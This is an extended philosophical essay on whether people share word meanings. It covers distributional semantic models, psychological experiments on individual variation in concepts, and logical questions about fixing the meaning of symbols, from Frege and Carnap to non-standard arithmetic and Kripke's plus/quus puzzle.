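Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, criticized the philosopher Paul Churchland's attempt to measure similarity of meaning as distance in an abstract space. They asked what the dimensions of such a space stand for, and how anyone could compare two people whose spaces had different dimensions. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, tried to answer them with models built from text.

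A distributional model represents a word by recording which other words occur near it. In a small example that Grindrod and colleagues made up, three words have these counts:

| | near "paws" | near "bark" | near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector. A common measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

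cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For counts like these, the similarity is 1 if two words occur with the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they occur with no words in common. Here it is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

Such a model is holistic because each word's vector depends on the other words, so new text can change many vectors at once. To see how much this matters, Grindrod and colleagues built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, by counting the ten words on either side of each occurrence of a word. They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words and rebuilt the model.

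The effect on "glass" was large. Stein used the word only twice, and Hemingway used it five times, in a story set in a café. The words most similar to it changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". But "know", which Stein used 1,405 times and Hemingway only three, barely changed. Its similarity to "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its nine nearest neighbours stayed the same, in the same order.

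Grindrod and colleagues conclude that similarity of meaning should depend on a word's relations to other words, not on its position in the space. Rotating the whole space would change every word's position but not its neighbours. We can also compare lists of neighbours from two spaces with different dimensions, which answers one of Fodor and Lepore's questions.

The results were similar on a larger scale. The team trained one model on about 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same articles plus 21 million words of philosophy. The word "can" kept all its nearest neighbours, though two changed places. "Atomism", which occurred nine times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the philosophy texts, lost three of its ten nearest neighbours. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the training starts from random numbers and gives slightly different results each time.

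The experiments show that a holistic system needn't change much when somebody adds to it. They are weaker evidence about two speakers, because each compared a body of text with the same text plus an addition. Stein's novel made up more than 99 per cent of the enlarged corpus, whereas two people may have heard and read very different things.

The method also only partly answers the objection that similarity requires something identical. To compare two lists of neighbours, we have to match "understand" on one list with "understand" on the other. We can match them by spelling, without assuming that the word means the same in both, but this can't show what the words refer to. People on Earth and Twin Earth could write the same sentences about "water", giving it the same list of neighbours, while talking about different liquids.

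### Racehorses and peanuts

A critic may still ask how similar two meanings have to be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that we could find out by observing when people complain of a misunderstanding, or that success may be a matter of degree. In their example, someone says he likes peas and is then served marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. He and the cook understood each other fairly well, but not well enough for the cook to serve peas he likes.

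Disagreement is harder to treat as a matter of degree, because either two people can both be right or they can't. Suppose one racing fan says the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, and another denies it. They know the same facts about the horse, but one uses "athlete" for animals as well as people, and the other only for people. Their dispute is merely verbal, because they would have nothing left to disagree about if they replaced the word with what they meant by it. If they disagreed about whether Secretariat had won a certain race, they would still disagree after dropping the word "athlete".

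A strict holist can't draw this distinction. If every difference of belief changes the meanings of our words, people who disagree never mean the same thing, and all disputes are verbal. Saying that the meanings are similar doesn't solve the problem, because the fans' meanings of "athlete" are similar too, and match for every human runner and swimmer. We have to ask whether the difference in meaning affects the case the speakers are discussing. Two neighbours may disagree about whether a large shrub is a tree, but if the plant in the garden is an oak, and one says there is a tree there and the other says there isn't, they really contradict each other.

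The same applies to what we learn from other people. Suppose a cook who doesn't count peanuts as nuts tells a guest, "There are no nuts in this sauce." The guest is allergic to peanuts and does count them as nuts. They mean very similar things by "nuts", since they agree about almonds, walnuts and nearly everything else. But if the sauce contains peanuts, she comes to believe something false and dangerous, although the cook has told her something true. If it contains no peanuts, her belief is true only by luck, as Jones's was, and she hasn't learned from the cook that the sauce is safe.

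Pollock, in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, argues that it can be hard to gain knowledge from people outside our own circle because they are less likely to use and interpret words as we do. The difficulty is greatest when nobody notices the difference. A guest who thinks to ask the cook, "No peanuts either?" can find out what she needs to know, even if they never agree on what counts as a nut.

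## How far do people's meanings differ when they are measured?

The cook and his guest drew the boundary of "nuts" in different places, and neither knew it. To find out how common such hidden differences are, we need to compare many people. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers on abstract concepts, points out that psychologists who study words have usually averaged people's answers, which hides the differences between individuals. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) kept the individual answers and used them to estimate how many different concepts people attach to the same word. They used "concept" to mean whatever a person's mind connects with the word, and measured it indirectly by asking about similarities and features.

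### Is a penguin more like a whale or a chicken?

In the first experiment, 1,799 people in the United States answered questions online. Half of them judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and answered questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" The list had ten animals, so the nine besides the target made 36 pairs, and each person judged every pair twice. Each time, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

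People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they weren't answering at random. But they often disagreed with one another. *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?*, by Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, gives the example of whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale. In the study, 44% of people chose "whale", and they thought 75% of people would do the same.

This overconfidence was typical. People expected about two thirds of the others to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as about 80%. Most people thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. They expected more agreement on the questions where nearly everyone agreed, so they had some awareness of the differences.

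One of the paper's figures is puzzling. Marti and colleagues report an average "intersubject reliability" of 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%, and say this means that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share *p* of people choose "whale" and the rest choose "penguin", the chance that two random people agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

For the seal, this is 0.44² + 0.56², or about 51%. An even split gives 50%, and any other split gives more. In a sample of ninety people the figure could be slightly below 50%, but not as low as the reported 33%, so that number must measure something other than simple agreement. The main text gives no formula for it, but the other results don't depend on it.

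### Sorting people into groups

Two people who disagree about one pair of animals don't necessarily have different concepts, since people change their own answers 12% of the time. The researchers therefore needed a way to decide how much disagreement counts as a difference in concepts. They used a statistical model to group people whose 36 answers were similar. Each group stands for one variant of the concept.

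The model balances simplicity against fit. Putting everybody in one group is simple, but it explains the answers badly if people differ a lot. A separate group for each person explains the answers perfectly but doesn't show what people share. The model therefore starts by treating fewer groups as more probable. With four people, for example, it starts with a probability of 6/24 that all four belong together and 1/24 that each belongs alone.

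The answers then change these probabilities. The researchers set the model so that two members of a group would agree on a question 88% of the time, which is how often people agreed with themselves. Members of different groups would agree half the time by chance. Each agreement between two people therefore multiplies the odds that they belong to the same group by about 1.76 (0.88 / 0.5), and each disagreement multiplies those odds by about 0.24 (0.12 / 0.5).

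For two people considered on their own, the model starts with even odds that they belong in one group. One group becomes more likely than two if they agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions, and less likely if they agree on only 25. In the real sample, the answers of everyone else in a group also matter, so there is no fixed cut-off. But the example shows that people can have "different concepts" in this sense while agreeing on more than two thirds of the questions.

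With about a hundred people for each word, the model found between 5 and 13 groups for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. A sample of that size will miss some rare variants. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some of the insects in a forest and want to know how many species live there. If they caught many species only once, there are probably others they haven't caught at all. One standard estimate is

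S = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

Here S_obs is the number of species observed, n is the number of individuals caught, f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once, and f₂ is the number caught exactly twice. Suppose 100 people fall into eight groups, four of which have one member and two of which have two. The estimate is then 8 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 12 variants in the whole population.

Marti and colleagues used a refined version of this formula that also accounts for groups with three and four members. They estimated that the population has about 5 to 50 variants, depending on the word, and summarised this as at least 10 to 30 variants for even common nouns. They think this is probably too low, because people who agreed on these 36 questions might have disagreed on others.

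### The chance that two people share a variant

The number of variants alone doesn't determine how often two people will differ, because most people might have the same one. Suppose half the population has one variant of a concept, 30% has a second and 20% has a third. The chance that two random people both have the first is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. For the second it is 0.09 and for the third 0.04. The chance that they share a variant is the sum of these, 0.38.

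Now suppose there are twenty-one variants, but 80% of people have the same one and each of the others belongs to 1%. The chance that two people share a variant is about 64%, although there are seven times as many variants. People may therefore differ less than a count of "ten to thirty" suggests.

The chance that two people shared a variant ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, the psychologist Celeste Kidd, the team's senior member, puts the chance for "penguin" at around 12%, slightly below the paper's lowest figure for an animal. Eight equally common variants would give a similar chance, 12.5%.

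The second experiment measured features instead of similarities. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others then answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Each judged two animals or two politicians on 105 features and answered every question twice. They gave the same answer both times in 86% of cases. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but disagreed about whether he is interesting.

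The model found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, which is close to the first result. The team also compared the two experiments word by word and reported a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the numbers of groups. The experiments agree well about the general amount of variation, but the cosine is weak evidence that they agree about which words vary most. The numbers are all positive and not very far apart, and two such lists can easily have a cosine of about 0.9 even if different words have many groups in each.

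Marti and colleagues also point out that people may have disagreed about "graceful" and not about seals. Someone who thinks of grace as a way of moving on land will say no, and someone who thinks of a seal under water may say yes. We can't tell from the experiment which word causes the disagreement.

### Unclear cases and clear ones

People might also differ only about unclear cases. The linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels of various heights and widths and asked whether each was a cup or a bowl. They agreed about the extreme shapes and disagreed about those in between. People with the same concept of a cup could still disagree in this way, because each may be unsure about the same vessels.

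In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate disagreement of this kind from differences in the concepts themselves. They used cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the shape of the mouth and eyebrows. In the first experiment, 253 people worked in chains. One person adjusted one feature of a random face to make it look as happy as possible, the next person adjusted another feature, and so on for 80 steps. In other chains, people tried to make the face look as sad as possible, or to make it as uncertain as possible whether the face was happy.

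A different group of 684 people then rated a selection of 1,028 faces, using one slider for each of six emotions, including happiness and sadness. The researchers combined these ratings into a positive and a negative score and measured how far apart people's scores were. As we would expect, people disagreed most about the ambiguous faces, where the average distance was 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the happy faces and 0.71 for the sad ones.

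On the "happy" slider alone, however, people's ratings varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. For "sad", ratings varied only slightly less for the clearly sad faces than for the ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that people's concepts of happiness and sadness differ even when nobody doubts which emotion a face shows.

They checked whether people's ratings simply vary more when they are high. After adjusting for how each person used the slider, they found that among the happy faces, people disagreed less about those with the highest ratings, which makes this explanation unlikely. But their conclusion still goes further than the evidence. Two people can agree that a day is hot even if only one would call it very hot, and we wouldn't usually say they mean different things by "hot". Similarly, people may have agreed on what counts as a happy face and differed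 over how happy a particular face looked.

People agreed more about words that clearly didn't fit. When they rated happy faces, their ratings varied less for "sad" than for "happy". It may be easier to agree on what a word doesn't apply to, which could help explain why large differences in people's judgments cause so little trouble.

Abstract words seem to produce more variation than concrete ones. In a 2021 study by the psychologists Wang and Bi, people sorted words by how similar their meanings were. Lupyan and colleagues report that even for concrete words, the correlation between two people's arrangements rarely exceeded 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Agreement on abstract words was even lower, and Liu and colleagues mention "relationship" and "scenery" as examples. This fits Locke's remark that a person can check his idea of blue against a violet but has no sample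 of justice to look at. But people consistently separated body parts from animals, and pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

### Different meanings or different beliefs?

In these experiments, two Americans had at most a one-in-three chance of sharing a concept of Joe Biden. They are still talking about the same man when they use his name, because otherwise his supporters and opponents couldn't disagree about him. On Kripke's account of names, the experiment measured what people believe about Biden and how they feel about him, not the meaning of "Joe Biden".

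The same objection applies to penguins. Kidd told Scientific American that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they haven't lifted one. Someone who has watched penguins waddle may think they are heavy, while someone who has learned that birds have light skeletons may think they are light. This explains the disagreement well, but as a difference in beliefs about the same birds. Weighing a penguin would help to settle it without anyone having to learn a new meaning for "penguin".

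Another objection to the similarity questions is that people's answers depend on the respect in which they compare things. A penguin is like a chicken in its anatomy and like a whale in where it finds its food. Two people could know this, and agree about everything else to do with penguins, but give different answers because one was thinking of anatomy and the other of habitat. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that different answers still show some underlying difference between people. That is true, but the difference may be only in what came to mind first. The 88% consistency doesn't rule this out, because a person who thought of anatomy the first time would probably do so again a few minutes later.

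The researchers' best reply is that on some theories, such as semantic holism, the meaning of a word does depend on the features and other words that a person connects with it. But the experiments can't show that holism is true, and a follower of Putnam could accept every result and say that people only have different information about penguins. Matching answers on these tasks don't guarantee that two people have the same concept either, as *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate without agreeing on concepts, notes.

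Differences in what people apply a word to would be better evidence. The psychologist James Hampton gave Scientific American the example of "uncle". A four-year-old thinks of an uncle as a person who brings Christmas presents and gets on well with her parents, but by eight she thinks of him as a parent's brother. The younger child would count a generous family friend as an uncle and might not count a parent's brother whom her parents dislike. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether penguins are graceful will still apply the word "penguin" to the same birds.

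Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, tested more directly how people apply words. They asked 104 people many questions such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child and whether dusk is day or night. They used a model to estimate that each word had about five variants of meaning, or about seven when they removed the model's bias toward fewer groups. People again tended to overestimate how many others would agree with them.

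These questions are closer to what we want to know, but the researchers deliberately chose cases that would divide people, so the results don't show how often people apply "adult" or "day" differently in ordinary life. If "day" is vague, English has no rule about whether dusk counts as day, and two people with exactly the same concept could give different answers because they had to choose one. Other questions were about morals. People who disagree about whether it is just to execute a murderer may still mean the same thing by "justice", which is why they can argue about it.

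"Hazard" is a clearer case of a difference in meaning. To a toxicologist, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, however unlikely. By that standard water is a hazard, because drinking far too much can harm you. Most other people use "hazard" for things that are actually dangerous. Martí and colleagues describe a case in which cancer specialists called coffee a hazard, and a Californian judge then ruled that sellers must warn their customers. They think the judge probably took "hazard" to mean that drinking coffee was dangerous, though this is a guess. If they are right, the misunderstanding had nothing to do with anyone's beliefs about coffee, and the specialists could have prevented it by saying how likely the harm was.

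Courts sometimes have to choose between meanings. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court decided that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning rather than its botanical one. An importer and a botanist could have agreed on every fact about tomatoes and still needed that ruling. A court can settle such a question only for the law, and "ordinary meaning" is a less helpful guide where ordinary speakers disagree.

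### Testing "red"

Russell thought that people learn the meaning of "red" by seeing red things. If he was right, two people with ordinary eyesight might be expected to mean much the same by it. Psychologists often take this for granted. For example, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *Shades of confusion*, studied which colours people associate with various words. They checked that participants were paying attention by asking them to pick suitable colours for words such as "red", "orange" and "yellow", and excluded 129 of the 733 for failing such a check, and others for colour-blindness.

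The precaution was sensible, since most people passed and those who failed had probably not read the question. But it meant the experiment could not have found anyone who sincerely used "red" for something else. Passing also shows only that people apply the word to roughly the same colours, so Locke's two men would both have passed, even if the violet looked to one of them the way the marigold looked to the other.

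Judgments of similarity could reveal some differences of that kind. Suppose two people each rate how alike every pair of colours looks. For each person we make a map on which similar colours lie close together. We then remove the colour names, so that we don't assume the two people's reds correspond, and match the points on one map to those on the other in the way that best preserves the distances between points. If we put the names back and find red matched with red, orange with orange, and so on, the two people see the same pattern of similarities.

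If violets and marigolds swapped colours for one man and every other colour stayed the same, this method could detect it, because he would say that marigolds looked more like a blue sky than like an orange. But the method can fail if the map is symmetrical. For example, if the map has only red, orange and yellow, with orange halfway between the other two, then matching one person's red with the other's yellow, and yellow with red, preserves all the distances as well as the correct match does. Adding more colours helps if they make the map asymmetrical, so that only one match fits.

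Even a perfect match between two people's answers would not prove that red looks the same to both, because their experiences could differ in a way that preserved every similarity between colours. The two people would certainly share a set of relations, such as that red is more like orange than like green. As we saw earlier, Russell's own principles allow people to share meanings of this kind, because they concern universals and not private patches of colour. If "red" also has to express exactly how the colour looks to each of us, comparing our answers cannot settle whether we mean the same by it.

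### Agreeing on a colour for "fairness"

People get along well in conversation despite the differences found in these experiments. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that the differences may not matter in everyday talk, that people may quickly repair or work around misunderstandings, or that serious misunderstandings may be more common than we realise. The first is plausible for "penguin", because few conversations depend on how similar a penguin is to a whale. Murthy and colleagues tested the second with a game in which people had to communicate with colours instead of words.

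In the first part of one study, people chose which of 88 coloured squares they most associated with each word they saw. There were 200 words in all, and each person saw 40 of them twice. Most people chose similar colours for words like "lemon", but their choices varied much more for words like "fairness". The words people disagreed on most were also the ones for which individuals changed their own answers most. But a person's two answers were still closer together than the answers of two different people, so the disagreement didn't come only from people being unsure of their own answers.

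People were good at predicting which colour associations others would share. Across the words, the correlation between expected and actual agreement was 0.88. This result and the finding that people badly overestimate agreement about animals and politicians can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. A correlation can be high even if people overestimate agreement on every word, as long as they expect more agreement on "lemon" than on "fairness". The colour study shows that people knew which words would get more agreement, but not that they knew how much agreement each would get. The tasks may also differ, since everybody knows that "fairness" has no obvious colour, while nothing about the word "penguin" suggests that people will disagree.

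In the game, 107 pairs of people played with some words whose colours most people agreed on and others whose colours they didn't. Both players saw the same four words. The speaker also knew which word was the target and chose a coloured square to send to the listener, who had to guess the word. Afterwards the listener saw the correct answer and the speaker saw the guess. The players took turns as speaker, and each word came up six times.

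| | Correct guesses in first round | Correct guesses in last round |
|---|---|---|
| Words with varied associations | about 54% | about 78% |
| Words with shared associations | about 67% | about 91% |

A listener guessing at random would have been right 25% of the time. After the game, the partners' colour associations had moved closer together for the words they had used. They had hardly changed for similar words they hadn't used, so the improvement wasn't just a result of practice in choosing colours. The player who spoke second had already seen some of the first player's choices, and ended up using colours closer to the first player's original associations than to their own.

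This resembles Davidson's account of how hearers adjust their expectations to fit what a particular speaker means. It also shows that people don't need to start with the same associations to communicate, since even the pairs given the harder words did much better than chance in the first round. But it doesn't support Russell's claim that sharing meanings would make conversation impossible, because people did better from the start when their associations were more alike, and improved as their associations became more alike.

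The game is limited as evidence about ordinary words, because the players learned to use a colour as a signal for "fairness", which they could do without changing their minds about what fairness is. Murthy and colleagues also doubt that a single game would permanently change anyone's associations. A slang word can gradually acquire a new meaning across a community, but only if people keep using it that way with many different partners.

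The players were also helped by finding out after every guess whether they had understood each other. People often lack this feedback. In a conversation about a hazard or a sauce without nuts, a misunderstanding may go unnoticed until someone acts on it. People can ask what a word means, but they have little reason to if they think most others already agree with them.

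## Do the symbols of logic and mathematics have a fixed meaning?

The cook and his guest misunderstood each other because nobody had laid down what "nuts" covers. Logicians can lay down rules for a symbol before anyone uses it, and Frege hoped this would keep misunderstandings out of mathematics. In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), he explained that he designed the concept-script, his notation for proofs, to derive arithmetic from the laws of logic without gaps in the reasoning.

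### A proof that anyone can check

"Every person loves some city" can mean that each person has a favourite city, or that there is one city everybody loves. In the notation that grew out of Frege's, the two readings are different formulas:

∀x (x is a person → ∃y (y is a city ∧ x loves y))

∃y (y is a city ∧ ∀x (x is a person → x loves y))

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no earlier system of logic could express statements of this kind. The American logician Alonzo Church (1956), in *Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, gives another example of how ordinary grammar misleads. If I have seen a portrait of John Wilkes Booth, and Booth assassinated Lincoln, then I have seen a portrait of an assassin of Lincoln. But if I have seen a portrait of somebody, and somebody invented the wheeled vehicle, it doesn't follow that I have seen a portrait of its inventor. In English, "somebody"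 goes where a name would, but in formal notation it becomes "∃x", so the two arguments are easy to tell apart.

A formal system also has rules that determine which strings of symbols are sentences, which sentences are axioms and which steps from one sentence to another are allowed. Frege was the first to suggest that logicians should state their rules of inference and keep them separate from the axioms. In 1879 he stated one rule but used two more without saying so. In the system he published in 1893, he stated all twelve of its rules.

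The first two axioms in *Begriffsschrift*, in modern notation, are A → (B → A) and (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)), where any formulas may take the place of A, B and C. The main rule says that from A and A → B we may infer B. Here is a proof of p → p:

1. (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)), by the second axiom
2. p → ((p → p) → p), by the first axiom
3. (p → (p → p)) → (p → p), from lines 1 and 2
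4. p → (p → p), by the first axiom
5. p → p, from lines 3 and 4

Someone who didn't know that the arrow means "if … then" could check this proof by comparing shapes. Church thought that people could communicate with a notation only if it allowed this. If there were no sure method for telling whether a list of formulas was a proof, a reader could fairly demand a proof that it was one. Even in such a notation, there may be no sure method for finding a proof or for showing that a sentence has none.

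Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* had the same aim but pursued it less carefully. In 1944, Kurt Gödel complained that it lacked a precise statement of its syntax, the rules for forming and transforming strings of symbols, and that it was a step back from Frege in this respect.

An exchange between Frege and Russell shows how much such a notation can achieve. One of Frege's axioms of 1893, Basic Law V, implies that the class of Fs is the same as the class of Gs if and only if exactly the same things are F and G. Sterrett (2004), in *How Many Thoughts Can Fit in the Form of a Proposition?*, quotes Frege's remark that he could see a dispute arising only over this law, and takes him to have worried that some readers might not grasp the thought it expressed. In 1902 Russell wrote to Frege that the system led to a contradiction. The system allows us to speak of the class of all classes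 that are not members of themselves, and this class is a member of itself if and only if it is not.

Frege was shaken when Russell showed him that his axioms were inconsistent, but he didn't reply that Russell must mean something else by "class". By 1904 they were arguing by letter over whether Mont Blanc itself, with all its snow, is part of what a sentence about the mountain expresses. Although they disagreed about what meaning is, Russell's proof of the inconsistency was beyond dispute.

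### Symbols without an interpretation

A proof that we can check by comparing shapes is valid whatever the shapes stand for. Church in fact set up his systems without any meaning at first. Such a system becomes a language only when somebody gives it an *interpretation*, an assignment of objects, properties or truth values to its symbols. Take the formula

∀x ∃y Rxy

The formula ∀x∃y R(x, y), read as "for every x there is some y such that x stands in relation R to y", is true if the variables range over whole numbers and R means "is smaller than", since every whole number is smaller than some other. It is false if they range over the people in a room and R means "is shorter than", because nobody in the room is taller than the tallest person. The rules of logic apply equally well to both interpretations. As Russell remarked of *Principia*, a notation of this kind has syntax but no vocabulary.

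The German mathematician David Hilbert thought that axioms could also define the terms they contain. In his 1899 geometry, "point" and "line" have only the meaning that the axioms give them. Frege objected in a letter that he couldn't tell from Hilbert's axioms whether his pocket watch was a point. His complaint was fair, since many different collections of objects could satisfy the axioms.

In 1943, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published a result showing that the rules for logical symbols such as "or" and "not" do not fully determine their meaning. Carnap, who had attended Frege's lectures, had once thought that they did. *Carnap on Quantum Mechanics* (2023) quotes his statement that we may choose any axioms and rules we like, and that the choice will determine what the basic logical symbols mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he had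 even considered truth tables a less exact way of explaining these symbols.

### What a detective knows

In an ordinary truth table, "p or q" is true exactly when at least one of its parts is true, and "not-p" is true exactly when p is false. Carnap asked whether any other way of calling sentences true or false would fit all the rules of propositional logic.

Suppose we call a sentence true if it is a theorem of propositional logic, and false if it isn't. Whatever follows from theorems is itself a theorem, so no rule ever leads from true sentences to a false one. Now let p be "It is raining". Neither p nor "not-p" is a theorem, so both are false. But "p or not-p" is a theorem, so it is true. The rules of logic therefore allow an "or" sentence to be true when both its parts are false.

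A detective who draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows may know that the butler or the cook did it without knowing which. If we count as "true" exactly those sentences she knows, every rule of logic still leads from truths to truths, yet the "or" sentence counts as true when neither of its parts does. Someone who only observed which inferences people accept couldn't tell whether they used the rules to preserve truth or to preserve what the detective knows.

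"And" doesn't have this problem. From "p and q" we can infer p, and we can infer q, and from the two together we can infer "p and q". So on any interpretation that fits the rules, "p and q" is true exactly when both parts are. To fix the meaning of "or" in the same way, we would need a rule that took us from "p or q" to p and q as alternative conclusions, but an ordinary inference has only one conclusion.

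According to *A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014), Carnap proposed two remedies: rules for refuting sentences as well as proving them, and inferences with several conclusions, at least one of which must be true. Some later logicians have used rules for denial instead. Under one such rule, if it is correct to deny p and correct to deny q, it is correct to deny "p or q". If it is correct to deny a sentence exactly when it is false, then "p or q" must be false whenever both its parts are. The detective's case no longer fits the rules, because not knowing that the butler did it doesn't entitle her to deny that he did.

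In his review of Carnap's book, Church called Carnap's remedies "a concealed use of semantics". An inference with several conclusions seems to require that we already understand "or", and a rule for denial may require that we already understand "not". The second objection is weaker, since a child can refuse food long before she can use "not" in a sentence. But the rule also depends on people denying what is false, not merely what they can't establish, and the formulas alone can't show that people use denial this way.

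In *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016) took up Church's suggestion that we openly state what we assume about meaning. They assume that language is *compositional*, which means that the value of a complex sentence depends only on the values of its parts and how they are put together. Suppose for now that the value of a sentence is just whether it is true or false, and that p and q are both false. Then "p or q" must have the same value as "p or p", because each joins two false sentences with "or". But p follows from "p or p", so "p or p" can't be true when p is false. Therefore "p or q" is false too, as the truth table requires.

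"Not" also fails this test on Carnap's interpretation. Both p and "p and not-p" are false, but "not-p" is false while "not-(p and not-p)" is true because it is a theorem. Apart from the normal interpretation, the only compositional one left makes every sentence true. Bonnay and Westerståhl exclude it by requiring at least one sentence to be false.

The truth of a sentence often depends on more than whether its parts are true. On a day when it neither rains nor snows, "It will rain" and "It will snow" are both false, but "It will probably rain" may be true and "It will probably snow" false. Bonnay and Westerståhl therefore also consider richer values, and let a sentence stand for the set of possible situations in which it would be true. They prove that the rules together with compositionality still give "and", "or" and "not" their usual meanings. We got the odd result in the detective's case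 because we counted a sentence as true only if she knew it. If "The butler or the cook did it" instead stands for all the situations in which either of them did, "or" has its ordinary meaning for her too.

The reply works, but it assumes a good deal. As Bonnay and Westerståhl acknowledge, the learner must already know or guess what kind of thing a sentence stands for. People who have learned to talk know roughly what kind of language they are dealing with, but they didn't learn this from the rules of logic.

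"All" is harder, as Murzi and Topey also point out. Suppose there are three people in a room, Ann, Ben and a stranger for whom our language has no name. Bonnay and Westerståhl prove that the rules allow "everyone" to mean only Ann and Ben. We can still infer "Ann has a coat" from "Everyone has a coat", and following the rules never reveals that the stranger is left out. Bonnay and Westerståhl exclude this interpretation by requiring logical words to treat all objects alike. If Ann and Ben have coats and the stranger doesn't, "Everyone has a coat" comes out true. If Ann then gives her coat to the stranger, two of the three people still have coats, but the sentence becomes false, so this "everyone" treats Ann and the stranger differently.

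Koslow (2010), in *Carnap's Problem*, defends Church's opinion that none of this is a reason to revise classical logic. That seems right, because Carnap's interpretations don't make any valid inference invalid. They only show that accepting all the same inferences doesn't guarantee that two people mean the same by "or" and "all".

### A number beyond every ordinary number

Arithmetic needs symbols for zero, addition and the other operations, and axioms about them. The most important axiom is induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the next number after any number with that property has it too, then every number has it. In a *first-order* language, variables range only over numbers, so an axiom cannot generalize over all properties. Induction must instead be stated as an infinite list of axioms, one for each property that a formula of the language expresses.

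We can go further and accept as axioms all the first-order sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Even this doesn't exclude other interpretations. Add a new name, c, and these further axioms:

c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

Any finite selection from the enlarged list is true of the ordinary numbers if we choose a suitable c. If the largest number mentioned in the selected new axioms is a million, c can be a million and one. By the *compactness theorem*, if every finite part of a list of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes it true, so does the whole list. So there is an interpretation that makes every true sentence of arithmetic true and also contains a number greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number.

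There is more than one such number. Every number except zero comes directly after another, so there is a c − 1, and it is also beyond every ordinary number, because otherwise c would be ordinary. We can always subtract one more, so there is no smallest extra number. Either c or c − 1 is even, and half of the even one is also beyond every ordinary number.

Induction does not rule these numbers out. Zero is ordinary, and the number after an ordinary number is ordinary, so induction would show that every number is ordinary if some formula were true of exactly the ordinary numbers. The language has no such formula. The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem described such *non-standard* structures in the 1930s. Because they exist, two people could accept exactly the same first-order sentences of arithmetic while one person's "number" applied only to the ordinary numbers and the other's applied to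 the non-standard ones as well.

The German mathematician Richard Dedekind had in effect already found a way to prevent this. In *Was sind und was sollen die Zahlen?* (1888), he stated induction for every collection of numbers whatever, and not only for those that a formula can describe. In modern *second-order* notation:

∀P ((P0 ∧ ∀x (Px → P(x + 1))) → ∀x Px)

Dedekind proved that any two structures that satisfy the induction axiom and a few simpler ones have the same form. His proof matches the zero of one structure with the zero of the other, the next number with the next number, and so on. Zero in the first structure has a partner, and whenever a number has a partner, so does the number after it. By induction, every number in the first structure has a partner. The same argument works in the other direction, so neither structure has any numbers left over.

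Dedekind's theorem fixes the structure of the numbers but not what they are. In "What Numbers Could Not Be" (1965), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf imagined two boys who learn arithmetic from set theory. One learns that each number is the set of all smaller numbers, and the other that each number after zero is the set whose only member is the number before it. The boys get the same results when they count or do sums, but 3 is a member of 17 for only one of them. Benacerraf concluded that numbers aren't sets at all. Most mathematicians would hardly care which boy was right. The boys mean the same thing by "3" if that requires only that it have the same place in the series, but the theorem doesn't show that they do if it requires reference to the same object.

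A more serious reply is that "for every P" needs an interpretation too. In 1950 the logician Leon Henkin studied interpretations in which such phrases cover only some collections of numbers. If they leave out the collection of all ordinary numbers, the induction axiom can be true even if there are numbers beyond the ordinary ones. Dedekind's theorem therefore fixes the structure of the numbers only for people who already mean *every* collection by "every collection". We probably do mean that, but no further axiom can prove it, because someone could reinterpret that axiom too.

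### Plus and quus

Carnap and Skolem showed that a whole system of rules can fit more than one interpretation. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke questioned whether a person means anything definite by a single symbol he has used since childhood.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have said 5. All your earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

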